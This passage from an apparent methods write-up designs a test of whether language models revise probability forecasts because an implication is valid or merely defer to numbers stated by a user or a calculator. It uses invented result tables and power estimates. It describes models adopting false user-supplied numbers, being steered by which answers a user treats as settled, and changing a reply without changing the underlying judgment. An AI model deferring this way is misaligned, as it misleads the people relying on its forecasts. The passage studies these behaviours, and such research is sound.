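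Once the outcomes are known, the experimenter can compare the Brier scores of the revised forecasts with those of the plain re-asks. Changing a forecast from 0.15 to 0.24 improves the expected score if the real chance is above 0.195. Even if the real chance is exactly 0.24, the expected gain is only 0.0081. A study would need about 360 independent questions like this one for the expected gain to reach twice its standard error, so a small study could easily miss a real improvement.

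### Interpreting an invented result

Suppose the experimenter gets these results, where each percentage is the share of cases in which the model moves to the stated number:

| Source of the number | True implication | False implication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Calculator | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Nobody | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

The models accept 60% of the true implications that users state and 45% of the false ones, so only 15 points of the 60 depend on whether the implication is valid. If models land on each number 5% of the time when they are simply asked again, another 5 points would have occurred anyway. The remaining 40 points, two-thirds of the total, come from a tendency to adopt whatever number the user states. If the experimenter had tested only true implications, the 60% would have looked like good evidence that models correct themselves.

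Naming the user adds 20 points whether the number is true or false, so it makes the model more compliant but no better at recognising a valid implication. Naming a calculator adds even more, as one would expect from the work on in-context updating.

The 15-point difference is also uncertain. With 200 independent cases in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 11 to 19. The experimenter should report both rates as well as the difference, because a model that accepts every number and a model that ignores every number both have a difference of zero.

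Different explanations predict different patterns across the whole test:

| What the model does | True and false numbers | Source | Which answers the message treats as fixed | Plain re-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the sum and weighs its grounds | Accepts only true ones | Matters little | Gives much the same forecast each time | Revises if it notices the clash |
| Defers to the user | Accepts both | Moves most for the user | Forecast follows the message | Changes little |
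| Treats any stated number as evidence | Accepts both | Moves most for the calculator | Forecast follows the message | Changes little |
| Checks the sum but lets the message decide what to change | Accepts only true ones | Matters little | Forecast follows the message | Changes little |
| Benefits from a second attempt | Moves regardless of the number | Matters little | Gives much the same forecast each time | Improves just as much |

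The fourth pattern would be the easiest to mistake for good judgment. A model that fits it would reject every false number and become more coherent after every true one, yet a user could still steer its forecast by choosing which answers to treat as settled. Only varying which numbers are held fixed would reveal this.

### What would remain ambiguous

A model could favour true numbers without checking any sums. The true 0.24 comes from its own answers, so it may seem more plausible than 0.06. The experimenter could test for this by including some false numbers that the model has occasionally given when asked the same question repeatedly. If the model accepts those as readily as the true ones, it is probably judging by plausibility.

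Deferring can also be reasonable. A model that can't do a long calculation should usually trust a calculator, even though the calculator will occasionally be wrong. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be correct. The test is therefore most informative for implications the model can easily check for itself.

Final answers also don't show whether the model's judgment changed or only its reply. In two of Guo and Cui's simulations, pressure produced the same visible change of 0.9, but the judgment shifted by 0.8 in one and by only 0.1 in the other. The rest of the change was in the reply alone. Telling the model that only a private grader will see its answer could help separate a change in judgment from a change in reply, but only if the model believes this.

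The hardest case is a model that always resolves the inconsistency the same way, for example by lowering the 0.80 whichever message it receives. It may have good reason to doubt that number, or it may just have a habit of changing conditional probabilities. To find out, the experimenter could add the company's published staffing plan to half of the prompts, which gives the model a strong reason to keep the 0.80. A model that weighs its reasons should then change one of the other two answers instead.
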